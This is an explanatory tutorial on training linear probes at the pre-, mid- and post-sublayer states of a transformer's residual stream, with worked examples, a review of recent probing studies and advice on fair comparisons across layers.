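# Probing a transformer's residual stream layer by layer and between its attention and MLP sublayers

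## Residual streams, sublayers and linear probes

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal states contain. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, saves its intermediate values (its *activations*), and trains a small separate classifier, the *probe*, to predict some property of the input from those values alone. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to two papers on language from 2015 and one on image recognition from 2016.

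Most of today's large language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks of the same design. Each block has two parts, *attention* and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), and each part changes what passes through the block. Probes at every depth, including between the two parts of each block, show where in the stack a property can be read.

### The residual stream

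A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers in a table called the embedding matrix, where $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. Older models also add a vector that encodes the token's position in the text, while modern ones typically supply the position inside attention, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

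After embedding the tokens, the model keeps one vector per token position. Each attention and MLP sublayer computes an update and adds it to that vector, and the running total is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. So after $L$ blocks, the vector at each position is a sum of $2L+1$ terms: one embedding, $L$ attention updates and $L$ MLP updates.

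Each block adds to the stream rather than replacing its contents, so what an early block writes stays there until a later block writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads do roughly that, by reading a component of the stream and writing out its negative. The stream itself computes nothing, but it is the only route between blocks, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls it the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

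### Two additions per block

Write $\text{pre}_i$ for the stream at position $i$ as it enters a block. A standard block then does this:

$$\text{mid}_i = \text{pre}_i + \text{Attention}\big(\text{norm}(\text{pre}_1), \dots, \text{norm}(\text{pre}_i)\big)$$

$$\text{post}_i = \text{mid}_i + \text{MLP}\big(\text{norm}(\text{mid}_i)\big)$$

These are the *pre*, *mid* and *post* states. The post state of one block is the pre state of the next. Attention and the MLP are the block's two *sublayers*, and the vector that either one adds to the residual stream is a *sublayer output* or *update*. A *read point* is any place where a researcher takes activations for a probe. Ferrando and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both write the block this way, but omit the norm to keep the algebra short. Zhang and colleagues also list the mid state among the usual targets for probing.

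Attention takes the vectors at position $i$ and every earlier position, while the MLP takes one vector. Most of what we can learn by probing between the sublayers depends on this difference.

An attention sublayer consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. With $x_j$ standing for $\text{norm}(\text{pre}_j)$, one head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and the head computes them afresh for each input by comparing $x_i$ with every $x_j$. A head therefore takes a weighted mix of vectors from this position and earlier ones, transforms the mix linearly, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. Later positions are closed to it, because the model predicts text from left to right.

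The MLP's output at position $i$ is

$$W_{\text{out}}\, g\big(W_{\text{in}}\, \text{norm}(\text{mid}_i)\big)$$

The first matrix expands the vector, typically to $4d$ numbers. The nonlinear function $g$ acts on each of these numbers separately, and the second matrix brings the result back to $d$ numbers. (Many recent models add a third matrix that acts as a gate.) The MLP uses the same weights at every position and takes only that position's vector as input. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes attention as moving information between token positions and the MLP as transforming each token's vector independently.

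For example, the unfinished sentence *The author that the teachers admired blamed* may well continue with *himself* or *herself*. If it began with *The authors*, the next word might be *themselves*. To favour the right pronoun, the model needs the subject's number (singular or plural) to be available at *blamed*, which has the same form for both. If each word is one token, that information starts five positions back, at *author*, and no MLP can move it from there. An attention head can move it to *blamed* directly, or attention can move it in two steps, with one block carrying it from *author* to *admired* and a later block carrying it on to *blamed*. The MLP at *blamed* can then process it like anything else in the mid state, and may make it easier or harder to read.

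The norm is the last part of the equations to explain. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant and adds another. Without the learned constants, $(1, 1, 5, 5)$, which has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, becomes $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$, and so does $(10, 10, 50, 50)$. This normalization removes the vector's overall size and the average level of its coordinates, but keeps the pattern of differences between them. Geometrically, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, it projects the vector onto a hyperplane and then scales it to length $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm, a variant used in Llama 2, needs less computation because it skips the subtraction and only rescales.

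Each sublayer normalises its own copy of the residual stream, but the stream itself stays unnormalised. A probe that reads the raw mid state can therefore use the vector's length, which the MLP reading from the same point never receives.

This design is called *pre-norm* because the norm comes before the sublayer. The original 2017 transformer normalised the sum after each addition. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard and gives training stability as the reason. Some models use other block designs, and their read points need to be considered separately.

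### The probe

A *linear probe* is about the simplest classifier there is. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image classifiers, defined it for a hidden vector $h$ as

$$f(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per class and $b$ has one number per class, so $Wh + b$ is a list of scores, one for each class. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Subject number has two classes, so the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores for a sentence are 1.2 for plural and −0.8 for singular, the difference is 2 and the probe gives plural a probability of about 0.88.

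Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the probe gave to the correct class. In the example, $-\ln p$ is 0.13 if the sentence's subject is plural and 2.13 if it is singular, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. The language model stays frozen, so the probe's errors do not change its weights. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points of the network at once.

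With two classes, the probe's decision boundary is a hyperplane in the $d$-dimensional space of activations. The probe classifies activations on one side as plural and those on the other as singular. A hyperplane in $d$ dimensions can separate up to $d+1$ points in general position however they are labeled, so a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can fit 1,000 training sentences perfectly even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training data is therefore almost no evidence that the activations encode grammatical number.

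*Held-out accuracy* is the share of correct answers on examples that the probe did not train on. It measures how well the boundary fitted to the training sentences sorts new sentences of the same kind. It needs to be compared with a baseline, because when 70% of the sentences have singular subjects, a probe that ignores $h$ and always answers "singular" gets 70%. A property is *linearly decodable* at a read point if a linear probe's held-out accuracy there is higher than the relevant baseline. A property that fails this test may still be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

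The choice of examples also determines what the probe learns to detect. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians trained on politicians' names and random tokens. Such a probe cannot distinguish "is a politician" from "is a person", since hardly any of the random tokens concern people who are not politicians. The same problem can arise with the sentence about the author. If the nearer noun (*teachers*) always had the same number as the subject, a probe could score perfectly by reading the wrong noun.

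The *logit lens* is a related tool that needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate state by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result approximates the next-token prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining blocks.

### One question, thirteen read points

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the subject is plural, and to read the answer at the verb. She writes 2,000 sentences on the pattern of the one above, with varied nouns and past-tense verbs. Half have singular subjects, and the number of the second noun varies independently of the subject's. Each sentence comes in a singular and a plural version that differ only in the subject, and she keeps such pairs together when she sets 500 sentences aside for testing. She runs all of them through a frozen model with six blocks, saves the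 vector at the main verb at every read point, and trains one probe per read point. Her table of held-out accuracies might look like this. **The figures are invented.**

| Block | Pre | Mid (after attention) | Post (after MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 54% |
| 2 | 54% | 58% | 61% |
| 3 | 61% | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 86% | 87% | 93% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| 6 | 94% | 93% | 91% |

Each "Pre" entry after the first repeats the "Post" entry of the row above, because the two are the same vector, so the eighteen cells hold thirteen separate measurements. The top-left accuracy is exactly 50% because, before any attention has run, the vector at *blamed* is only the embedding of *blamed*, which is the same in the singular and plural versions of a sentence. The probe therefore gives both versions the same answer, which is right for one of them. An *accuracy curve* plots the thirteen measurements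 in order of depth.

A reader of such a table wants to know where the property becomes readable, which sublayer made it readable, and whether the model uses it.

In these invented figures, the number becomes decodable in block 3, though accuracy climbs slowly before then, so the exact depth depends on how much accuracy one requires. The jump from 61% to 84% occurs across the attention sublayer, as one would expect if a head had just copied the number from *author*. The rise from 87% to 93% in block 4 needs a different explanation because it occurs across an MLP, which reads only the mid state at that same position. Someone who had saved only the post states would see 61%, 86% and 93% and could not tell which rise came from attention and which from an MLP.

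The table does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe learns its own boundary, and the model may contain nothing that responds to the same direction in the stream. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that high probe accuracy alone does not imply that the model uses the information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the output.

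Hao and Linzen (2023) ran such an experiment for subject number in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They studied BERT, an older model that predicts a masked word from the text on both sides of it. They took one state per layer and none between the sublayers, so their results are evidence about depth and use but cannot separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP. They trained linear probes to find the directions that separate singular from plural subjects, then moved BERT's activations to the opposite side and checked whether it still preferred the correct choice between *is* and *are*. BERT preferred the correct form 91.7% of the time before the intervention, and the wrong form 84.6% of the time after they altered the vectors at all positions in layer 8.

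The effect depended on position as much as on depth. When the same change at layer 8 was made only at the subject's position, accuracy fell to 57.5%, about chance. By layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject's position had no effect, but directions learned at the verb's position and applied there in layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%.

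## Choosing where in each block to read

The invented table compared pre, mid and post states, but a probe can also take as input any of the several other vectors a block computes between them. The table below lists the usual candidates by their names in TransformerLens, a Python library that runs a language model and keeps its activations. The names come from the library's source code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026). As before, $d$ is the width of the residual stream.

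| Read point | Name in TransformerLens | Numbers per token | What a probe there tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre state | `resid_pre` | $d$ | Is the property readable before this block adds anything? |
| Normalised pre state | `normalized` | $d$ | Is it readable in the vector that attention receives? |
| One head's output | `result` | $d$ | Does this head's contribution carry it? |
| Attention output | `attn_out` | $d$ | Do the block's heads together carry it? |
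| Mid state | `resid_mid` | $d$ | Is it readable once attention has added its update? |
| Normalised mid state | `normalized` | $d$ | Is it readable in the vector that the MLP receives? |
| MLP hidden activations | `post` | about $4d$ | Is it readable from the MLP's neurons? |
| MLP output | `mlp_out` | $d$ | Does the MLP's update carry it? |
| Post state | `resid_post` | $d$ | Is it readable after the whole block? |

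Inside the MLP, `pre` and `post` mean before and after the nonlinear function $g$, and are unrelated to `resid_pre` and `resid_post`.

An update holds only one sublayer's contribution, so a probe can fail on it even when the property is easy to read from the stream. In the invented model, subject number reaches the verb in block 3 and stays in the stream there, so the heads of block 5 don't have to add it again. A probe can also succeed on an attention output that added no new information, because a head's mix includes the vector at *blamed* itself and the head may copy the subject number already there.

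Some of these vectors are linear functions of others, which limits what a linear probe can gain by moving between them. The MLP output is $W_{\text{out}}\,a$, where $a$ is the vector of hidden activations, and for any probe direction $w$,

$$w \cdot (W_{\text{out}}\,a) = (W_{\text{out}}^{\top} w) \cdot a$$

Every linear probe on the MLP output therefore has an exact equivalent on the hidden activations. The hidden activations hold at least as much linearly readable information as the output, but a probe on them has about four times as many weights to fit and may do worse when training examples are few. The same argument applies to single heads. TransformerLens provides each head's output both before multiplication by $W_O$, as the shorter vector `z`, and after it, as the full-width vector `result`. Every linear probe on `result` has an exact equivalent on `z`.

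### How much there is to store

A model with $L$ sequential blocks has $2L+1$ stream states: the first pre state, then a mid and a post state for every block. With 32 blocks that makes 65. (Counts in the literature can differ by one. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, get 26 for the 12 blocks of GPT-2, because they also count the token embedding before the model adds the position vector.)

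Storing the 65 stream states at one position from each of 10,000 examples, at width 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, takes $65 \times 4{,}096 \times 10{,}000 \times 2$ bytes, or about 5.3 GB. Storing every position of 100-token examples would take a hundred times as much, so it is better to choose the position before running the model.

The other read points need very different amounts of storage. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks of width 4,096, with 32 heads and 14,336 hidden activations in each block. For the same 10,000 positions, its hidden activations take about 9.2 GB. The full-width outputs of all its heads take 84 GB, compared with 2.6 GB for the short form. The normalised states need no extra storage, because the researcher can recompute them from the raw ones with the model's norm weights.

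In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) read vectors at eight points in every block of 24 models. They averaged the vectors at each point over the image's tokens during the forward pass, streamed the averages to disk, and fitted the probes afterwards. For one of the smaller image models, with 12 blocks, one batch of 512 images produced about 49,000 averages.

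### Capturing the vectors and checking them

In TransformerLens, `run_with_cache` returns the model's output and a cache of activations under names like `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, with blocks numbered from zero. The helper `accumulated_resid` stacks the stream states in order of depth, but it leaves out the mid states unless the user sets `incl_mid=True`. For the eight-block model in the library's examples, it returns 9 states by default and 17 with the mid states included. The helper's `apply_ln` option, which is for the logit lens, applies the model's final norm to every state, so the results differ from the normalised vectors that the sublayers receive.

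Many researchers load models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, where the option `output_hidden_states=True` returns a list called `hidden_states`. The list has $L+1$ entries, the embedding followed by one state per block. For a 32-block model, it contains 33 of the 65 stream states and omits the 32 mid states and all the sublayer outputs.

In the library's code for GPT-2, Llama and many similar models, the last entry of that list is the vector *after* the model's final norm, so the raw post state of the last block is also missing. The earlier entries are raw, so a jump or drop at the end of an accuracy curve drawn from the list might come from the norm alone. If multiplying the last entry by the output matrix gives the model's own scores for the next token, the entry already includes the norm.

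A researcher can get the missing vectors by attaching *hooks*, functions that PyTorch runs on a module's output, or *pre-hooks*, which it runs on a module's input. A pre-hook on the norm before the MLP captures the mid state, which is that norm's input. An output hook usually can't capture it because the mid state usually comes from a plain addition in the code, not from a module.

That norm is easy to misidentify by name. In Hugging Face's Llama code, it is `post_attention_layernorm`. Google's open Gemma 3 models also have a module of that name, but it normalises attention's output before it is added to the residual stream, and the norm before the MLP is `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. A pre-hook on `post_attention_layernorm` therefore captures the mid state in Llama and the bare attention output in Gemma 3.

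A few lines of code catch most such mistakes. In a standard block, these should hold for every token:

$$\text{pre} + \text{attention output} = \text{mid}, \qquad \text{mid} + \text{MLP output} = \text{post}$$

The post state of each block should also equal the pre state of the next. With 16-bit numbers, rounding leaves small differences, so the difference should be measured relative to the vectors' norm. A large difference means that a hook is in the wrong place or that the block isn't a standard one.

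The first pre state also provides a check on the token position. The singular and plural versions of a test sentence must have identical vectors at the verb in this state. If they differ, the code is probably reading the wrong token, which happens easily when it pads short sentences to a common length.

### Blocks in which the mid state changes or disappears

BERT and other post-norm models normalise after each addition. In the notation used so far, Vigneaux and colleagues write such a block as

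$$\text{mid} = \text{norm}_1\big(\text{pre} + \text{Attention}(\text{pre})\big), \qquad \text{post} = \text{norm}_2\big(\text{mid} + \text{MLP}(\text{mid})\big)$$

A post-norm block still has a mid state, and the MLP receives it directly, so there is no separate normalised version to choose. But the mid state no longer equals pre plus the attention output, so subtracting pre from it doesn't recover the attention update. The stream also stops being a plain running sum, because every norm rescales what the earlier sublayers wrote.

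Gemma 3 normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer:

$$\text{mid} = \text{pre} + \text{norm}'\big(\text{Attention}(\text{norm}(\text{pre}))\big)$$

The mid state keeps its usual meaning, but "attention output" can now mean the vector before or after the second norm. Only the vector after the norm is added to the stream. DINOv2, a family of image models, has a similar complication because it multiplies each sublayer's output by learned constants before adding it.

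GPT-J, a 28-block model from 2021, runs attention and the MLP side by side on the same normalised vector:

$$\text{post} = \text{pre} + \text{Attention}\big(\text{norm}(\text{pre})\big) + \text{MLP}\big(\text{norm}(\text{pre})\big)$$

This model has no mid state, so Vigneaux and colleagues read it at 29 points instead of 57. A researcher could add the attention output to the pre state and probe the sum, but no part of the network receives that vector. If attention brings the subject's number to *blamed* in one block, the first MLP that can use it is in the next block.

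More recent designs change the residual connection. With *attention residuals*, each sublayer receives a weighted mix of states from many earlier depths, and the model computes the weights for each input. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, examined a 28-layer model trained this way on a task where it had to look up a value in a list. On the questions it answered correctly, the current state averaged 34% of the weight in the mix that attention received at the last token, and 60% in the mix that the MLP received. The rest went to the embedding and to summaries of earlier groups of layers. So the vector that attention has just updated differs from the one the MLP receives, and a study of such a model should probe both.

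However, the weights are a poor guide to which source matters. When Javadov removed the embedding from the MLPs' mix, the log-probability of the right answer fell by 6.38. Removing the current state, which had more than twice the embedding's weight, lowered it by only 1.25.

*Hyper-connections* keep several residual streams per position, with learned weights that determine how each sublayer reads from and writes to them. A block therefore has no single mid vector. The closest equivalent is the mix of streams that the MLP receives. Alternatively, a probe can be trained on all the streams concatenated into one vector.

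### Which read point gives the most accurate probe

Odonnat and colleagues wanted to know which vector is the best input for a classifier, a practical question that differs from asking where in the network a property appears. Still, their experiment covers far more read points than most, including the mid state in both raw and normalised form.

Their eight vectors per block were the normalised pre state, the attention output, the raw and normalised mid states, the MLP's hidden vector before and after the nonlinear function, the MLP output, and the post state. They took nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, each with 1 to 12 billion parameters and with 284 blocks in total, and ran 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, including sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews and spotting clickbait. Multiplying vectors, blocks and tasks gives 54,528 evaluations,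 and a parallel study of 15 image models brings the total to more than 144,000. In every case they averaged the vectors over all the ordinary tokens of the text or image and trained a linear probe on the average.

The baseline was the post state of the last block, a common choice. The table gives its accuracy for each language model, averaged over the 24 tasks, and the gain in percentage points from reading elsewhere. A depth of 60% means about three fifths of the way through the blocks.

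| Model | Last post state | Post state at 60% | Normalised mid state at 60% | Best of all read points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
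| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The normalised mid state at 60% depth gained 2.44 points on average, while the post state at the same depth gained about 0.5. The fixed mid-state read point recovered 86% of the gain available from the best read point in each model. Searching every depth recovered 99.8% of that gain with the normalised mid state, but only 39% with the post state. The best depth was between 50% and 70% in all nine models.

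When read this way, Gemma 3 4B matched the average accuracy of GritLM-7B, a larger model trained to produce text representations.

The results behind these averages vary widely by task. The normalised mid state gained 10.9 points on a set of Polish reviews and 8.9 on a Bulgarian set, but lost 2.7 on a Korean sarcasm task. On two tasks about whether sentences are grammatical, it did no better than the post state at the same depth, and neither state scored far above 50%. Averaging over a whole text probably suits topic and sentiment better than grammar. At the least, these results are weak evidence about where to read a property like subject number at a single verb.

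### What the gain might come from

The normalised mid state and the post state have the same width, so the number of inputs to the probe can't explain the difference. But the states differ in two ways, since only the mid state is normalised and an MLP lies between them.

Odonnat and colleagues don't tabulate results for the raw mid state in language models, which would separate the effect of position from that of normalisation. But they searched every read point in every block, and a normalised mid state performed best in eight of the nine models. In those eight, it beat both the best raw mid state, which has the same position but no norm, and the best normalised pre state, which is the previous block's post state after a norm. So neither position nor normalisation alone seems to account for the whole gain. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the margins could be tiny and each norm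 has its own learned constants.

It's also not obvious why a norm should help a linear probe at all. LayerNorm turns a vector $h$ into

$$\gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta$$

where $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation of its coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A two-class probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ on the normalised vector produces the score

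$$\frac{\tilde{w} \cdot h}{\sigma(h)} + \tilde{b}$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ absorbs $\gamma$ and the subtraction of the mean, and $\tilde{b} = b + w \cdot \beta$. A linear probe on the raw vector can reproduce everything except the division by $\sigma(h)$. If $\tilde{b} = 0$, the division doesn't change the probe's predictions, because dividing by a positive number preserves the sign of the score.

Vigneaux and colleagues make the same argument for a different kind of probe and test it. Their *structural probe* learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. They score the probe by the share of the tree's links it recovers. On GPT-2, the best score was 0.7755 with raw states and 0.7741 with normalised ones. Across depths, the normalised states scored 0.005 lower on average.

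However, normalising the states moved GPT-2's best read point from the mid state of block 8 to the post state of block 7, on the other side of an attention sublayer, while the best score changed by 0.0014. The peak with raw states was also a mid state in BERT (again block 8 of 12) and in ModernBERT (block 15 of 22), but the shift in GPT-2 is a reason for caution about concluding that syntax is clearest just after attention.

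Normalisation matters little in Vigneaux and colleagues but does matter in the larger study by Odonnat and colleagues, and one likely reason is the amount of training data. Vigneaux and colleagues trained on a standard corpus with about 800,000 grammatical links. The language probes in Odonnat and colleagues followed a benchmark's protocol, with only 8 to 16 examples per class, a fixed penalty on large weights and at most 100 training steps. Under those conditions, the scale of the inputs can affect how well a probe fits, even when the information is the same. The image probes used standardised features, but the protocol for the language probes mentions no such step.

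Averaging over tokens may also matter. Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(50, 0.5)$, which the second token barely affects. Scaling each vector to length 1 first makes the average $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both tokens count equally. The norm in the language models does something close to this before the averaging, so its benefit might be smaller for a probe that reads one token.

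In the image results, the normalised mid state was the best read point in 9.3% of the 270 combinations of image model and dataset, and the MLP's hidden vector before the nonlinearity was best in 0.4%. That hidden vector is $W_{\text{in}}$ times the normalised mid state, plus a constant in some models. Because $W_{\text{in}}$ maps into a larger space, it normally loses nothing, so a linear probe can extract the same information from either vector. The two should perform equally well with unlimited data, so the gap must come from how the probes fit the vectors.

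The headline figures may also be too high. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best read points by test accuracy, and 60% is the average of the best depths on the same 24 tasks. They searched 128 read points in the smallest Llama model and 384 in the largest Gemma, and the highest of hundreds of noisy scores tends to overstate the true accuracy. This affects the fixed rule less than the best score for each model, because the rule uses a single choice for all nine models, and it gained at least 2.0 points in each. It still needs testing on new models and tasks.

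### A different winner in image models

For images, the MLP's hidden activations *after* the nonlinear function were the best read point in 64.8% of the 270 combinations. Reading them from the last block improved on the last post state in 63.7% of cases and recovered 42% of the best possible gain on average, compared with 32% for the best post state at any depth.

These activations are wider than the stream, so Odonnat and colleagues compared them with the equally wide vector from before the nonlinearity, using one model of about 300 million parameters from each of four families. The differences were smallest for DINOv3, where the last post state scored 79.8% on average, the vector before the nonlinearity 79.1% and the one after it 80.2%. The differences were largest for the supervised ViT, where the corresponding scores were 66.0%, 64.3% and 68.2%. The gain over the post state therefore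 came from the nonlinearity rather than from extra width alone.

The rule sometimes fails badly. In the smallest ViT, reading the last block's hidden activations lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, although activations from earlier blocks often beat the baseline. Across the 18 datasets, the best possible gain from choosing a read point rose with the baseline's error rate (rank correlation 0.87). For probes trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption worsened.

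The best read point for a classifier depends on the kind of model, the task and how the probe is trained. A researcher tracing where subject number becomes readable instead needs the $2L+1$ stream states, either all raw or all normalised, so that the vectors differ only in where they were read. If she compared a normalised mid state with a raw post state, she could mistake the effect of the norm for that of the MLP.

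### When a better separation score is not a better probe

In a LessWrong post, Cappelli argues that probes for harmful requests should read the MLP output instead of the residual stream, because it separates harmful from harmless prompts "2× to 6×" better. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against work that relies on language models. The largest gain was in layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, where the separation was 0.0632 for the stream after the block and 0.3924 for the MLP output. Cappelli thinks noise in the stream drowns out the signal.

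The post measures separation without training a classifier. Its score is the *cosine distance* between the average harmful vector and the average harmless vector, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This score depends heavily on anything the two classes have in common.

If two class means in two dimensions are $(10, 1)$ for harmful prompts and $(10, -1)$ for harmless ones, their cosine is $99/101$, so the cosine distance is about 0.02. Subtracting the shared part, $(10, 0)$, from every vector changes the means to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions, so the distance becomes 2. This hundredfold increase doesn't make the classes any easier for a linear probe to separate. The probe could already give the first coordinate zero weight, and the subtraction leaves every example's second coordinate unchanged.

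A residual stream may well contain a large shared part of this kind, since it accumulates everything written at a position, including whatever all the prompts have in common. The MLP output is a single update and needn't contain it. Cappelli reports that the score collapses when the block adds the MLP output back to the stream, and interprets this as a loss of signal. But adding $(10, 0)$ back to the two means in the example causes the same collapse without losing any signal.

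The score also leaves out how widely the examples scatter around their means, which matters as much to a classifier as the distance between the means. The MLP output might still be the better input for a probe, but showing this would require training probes on both vectors and testing them on new prompts. The post's default of eight prompts per class is too few for that. The published script also can't reproduce the comparison, because it reads only `hidden_states`, which contains no MLP outputs.

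Subtracting the overall average before computing the cosine would not fix the score. With two classes of equal size, the two class means would then point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine distance would be 2 at every read point where they differ at all.

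## Training probes that can be compared across layers

Suppose a probe scores 84% at one read point and 86% at the next. The difference might come from the activations, but it might also come from the data split, the size of the vectors, the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights, or a fit that stopped too early. To rule out these other causes, the researcher keeps whatever she can identical at every read point and adjusts the rest by a single rule.

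### Examples, labels and splits

She starts by fixing the examples, the labels and the token position, because changing any of them changes the task. The labels need particular care. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of Gemma-2-9B-IT's written reasoning, let the model continue, and trained probes to predict whether the continuation ignored, corrected or followed the error. The probes reached 99.9% with labels from a keyword rule, but the same kind of probe on the same features reached only 75.0% with labels from a language model judge. The keyword labels depended partly on which kind of alteration Jia and Mu had made, which inflated the first figure.

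Next she runs the model once and stores the vectors for all read points, so that row 17 is the same sentence everywhere.

A near-duplicate of a training sentence doesn't belong in the test set. In the subject-number experiment, every sentence has a twin with the opposite label. Suppose each pair has its own verb, and a random split puts the singular version in the training set and the plural version in the test set. The twins share a vector at the first pre state, so a probe that has fitted the training sentences closely will predict "singular" for both and get the plural one wrong. Test accuracy then falls below the 50% it should be. Deeper in the model, the twins' vectors move apart and the bias changes, so the leak distorts the shape of the accuracy curve as well as its height. Near-duplicates with the *same* label push accuracy up instead.

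Splitting by group fixes this by keeping all versions of a sentence on the same side of the train-test split. The effect can be small. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes on five model variants to detect a corrupted earlier answer in a chain of arithmetic problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Keeping all versions of a problem together changed the best AUROC by at most 0.003, though these probes were already so close to perfect that there was little room for change. Jia and Mu found a difference of up to 2 percentage points, which is larger than many differences between neighbouring read points.

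The right way to group examples depends on what the probe should generalise to. If the researcher keeps pairs together but uses the same nouns in the training and test sets, a probe that reads the vector at *authors* can succeed by memorising a list of plural nouns. Grouping by subject noun tests whether the probe works on nouns absent from the training set.

She also needs validation data to choose settings. She can divide the 1,500 training sentences into five parts, again by group, and use each part once as the validation set. She makes every choice without using the 500 test sentences.

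### Why vectors at different depths differ in scale

When a sublayer adds an update $u$ to a stream vector $h$, the squared length becomes

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

If $h$ has length 1 and receives 64 updates of length 1, its final length is $\sqrt{65}$, or about 8, when each update is at right angles to the stream, and 65 when they all point along it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes the norm's tendency to grow with depth to this alignment between the updates and the stream, and notes that early in a model's training the growth can be roughly linear in the number of layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth a well-known phenomenon in pre-norm transformers. The rate varies between models, and averaging the lengths of the cached activation vectors at each read point gives the rate for a particular model.

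*Massive activations* are extreme values in a handful of coordinates, usually at the first token or at other tokens with little meaning of their own. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they make a token's activations hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. They appear abruptly. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they arise after certain MLPs and stay at a similar size through the middle blocks, where only the residual connection maintains them. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they start in the early layers of a GPT model and of Pythia 160M, a small open language model.

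Normalization makes the next block's computation depend far more on the residual vector's direction than on its scale (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). A probe trained on raw states lacks this normalization, so it is more sensitive to differences in scale.

Massive activations are less of a problem for a probe than you might expect from their size, because they stay roughly constant across inputs, and subtracting the mean removes most of them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that they can dominate a vector's length while contributing little variance. They also rarely appear in the input to a probe that reads only the verb.

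### How scale changes the penalty

With 1,500 training sentences and 4,096-dimensional vectors, many different hyperplanes usually separate the training data perfectly. A penalty on large weights picks one of them, and the usual choice is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

where the first term is the cross-entropy and the offset $b$ carries no penalty.

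Now multiply every vector by 10. The weights $w/10$ produce exactly the scores that $w$ produced before, so the first term doesn't change. The penalty on them is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left\|\frac{w}{10}\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

If the residual stream grows tenfold between two read points with everything else in proportion, a fixed penalty $\lambda$ is 100 times weaker at the later one. This is because fitting the enlarged vectors with $\lambda$ is the same problem as fitting the original ones with $\lambda/100$.

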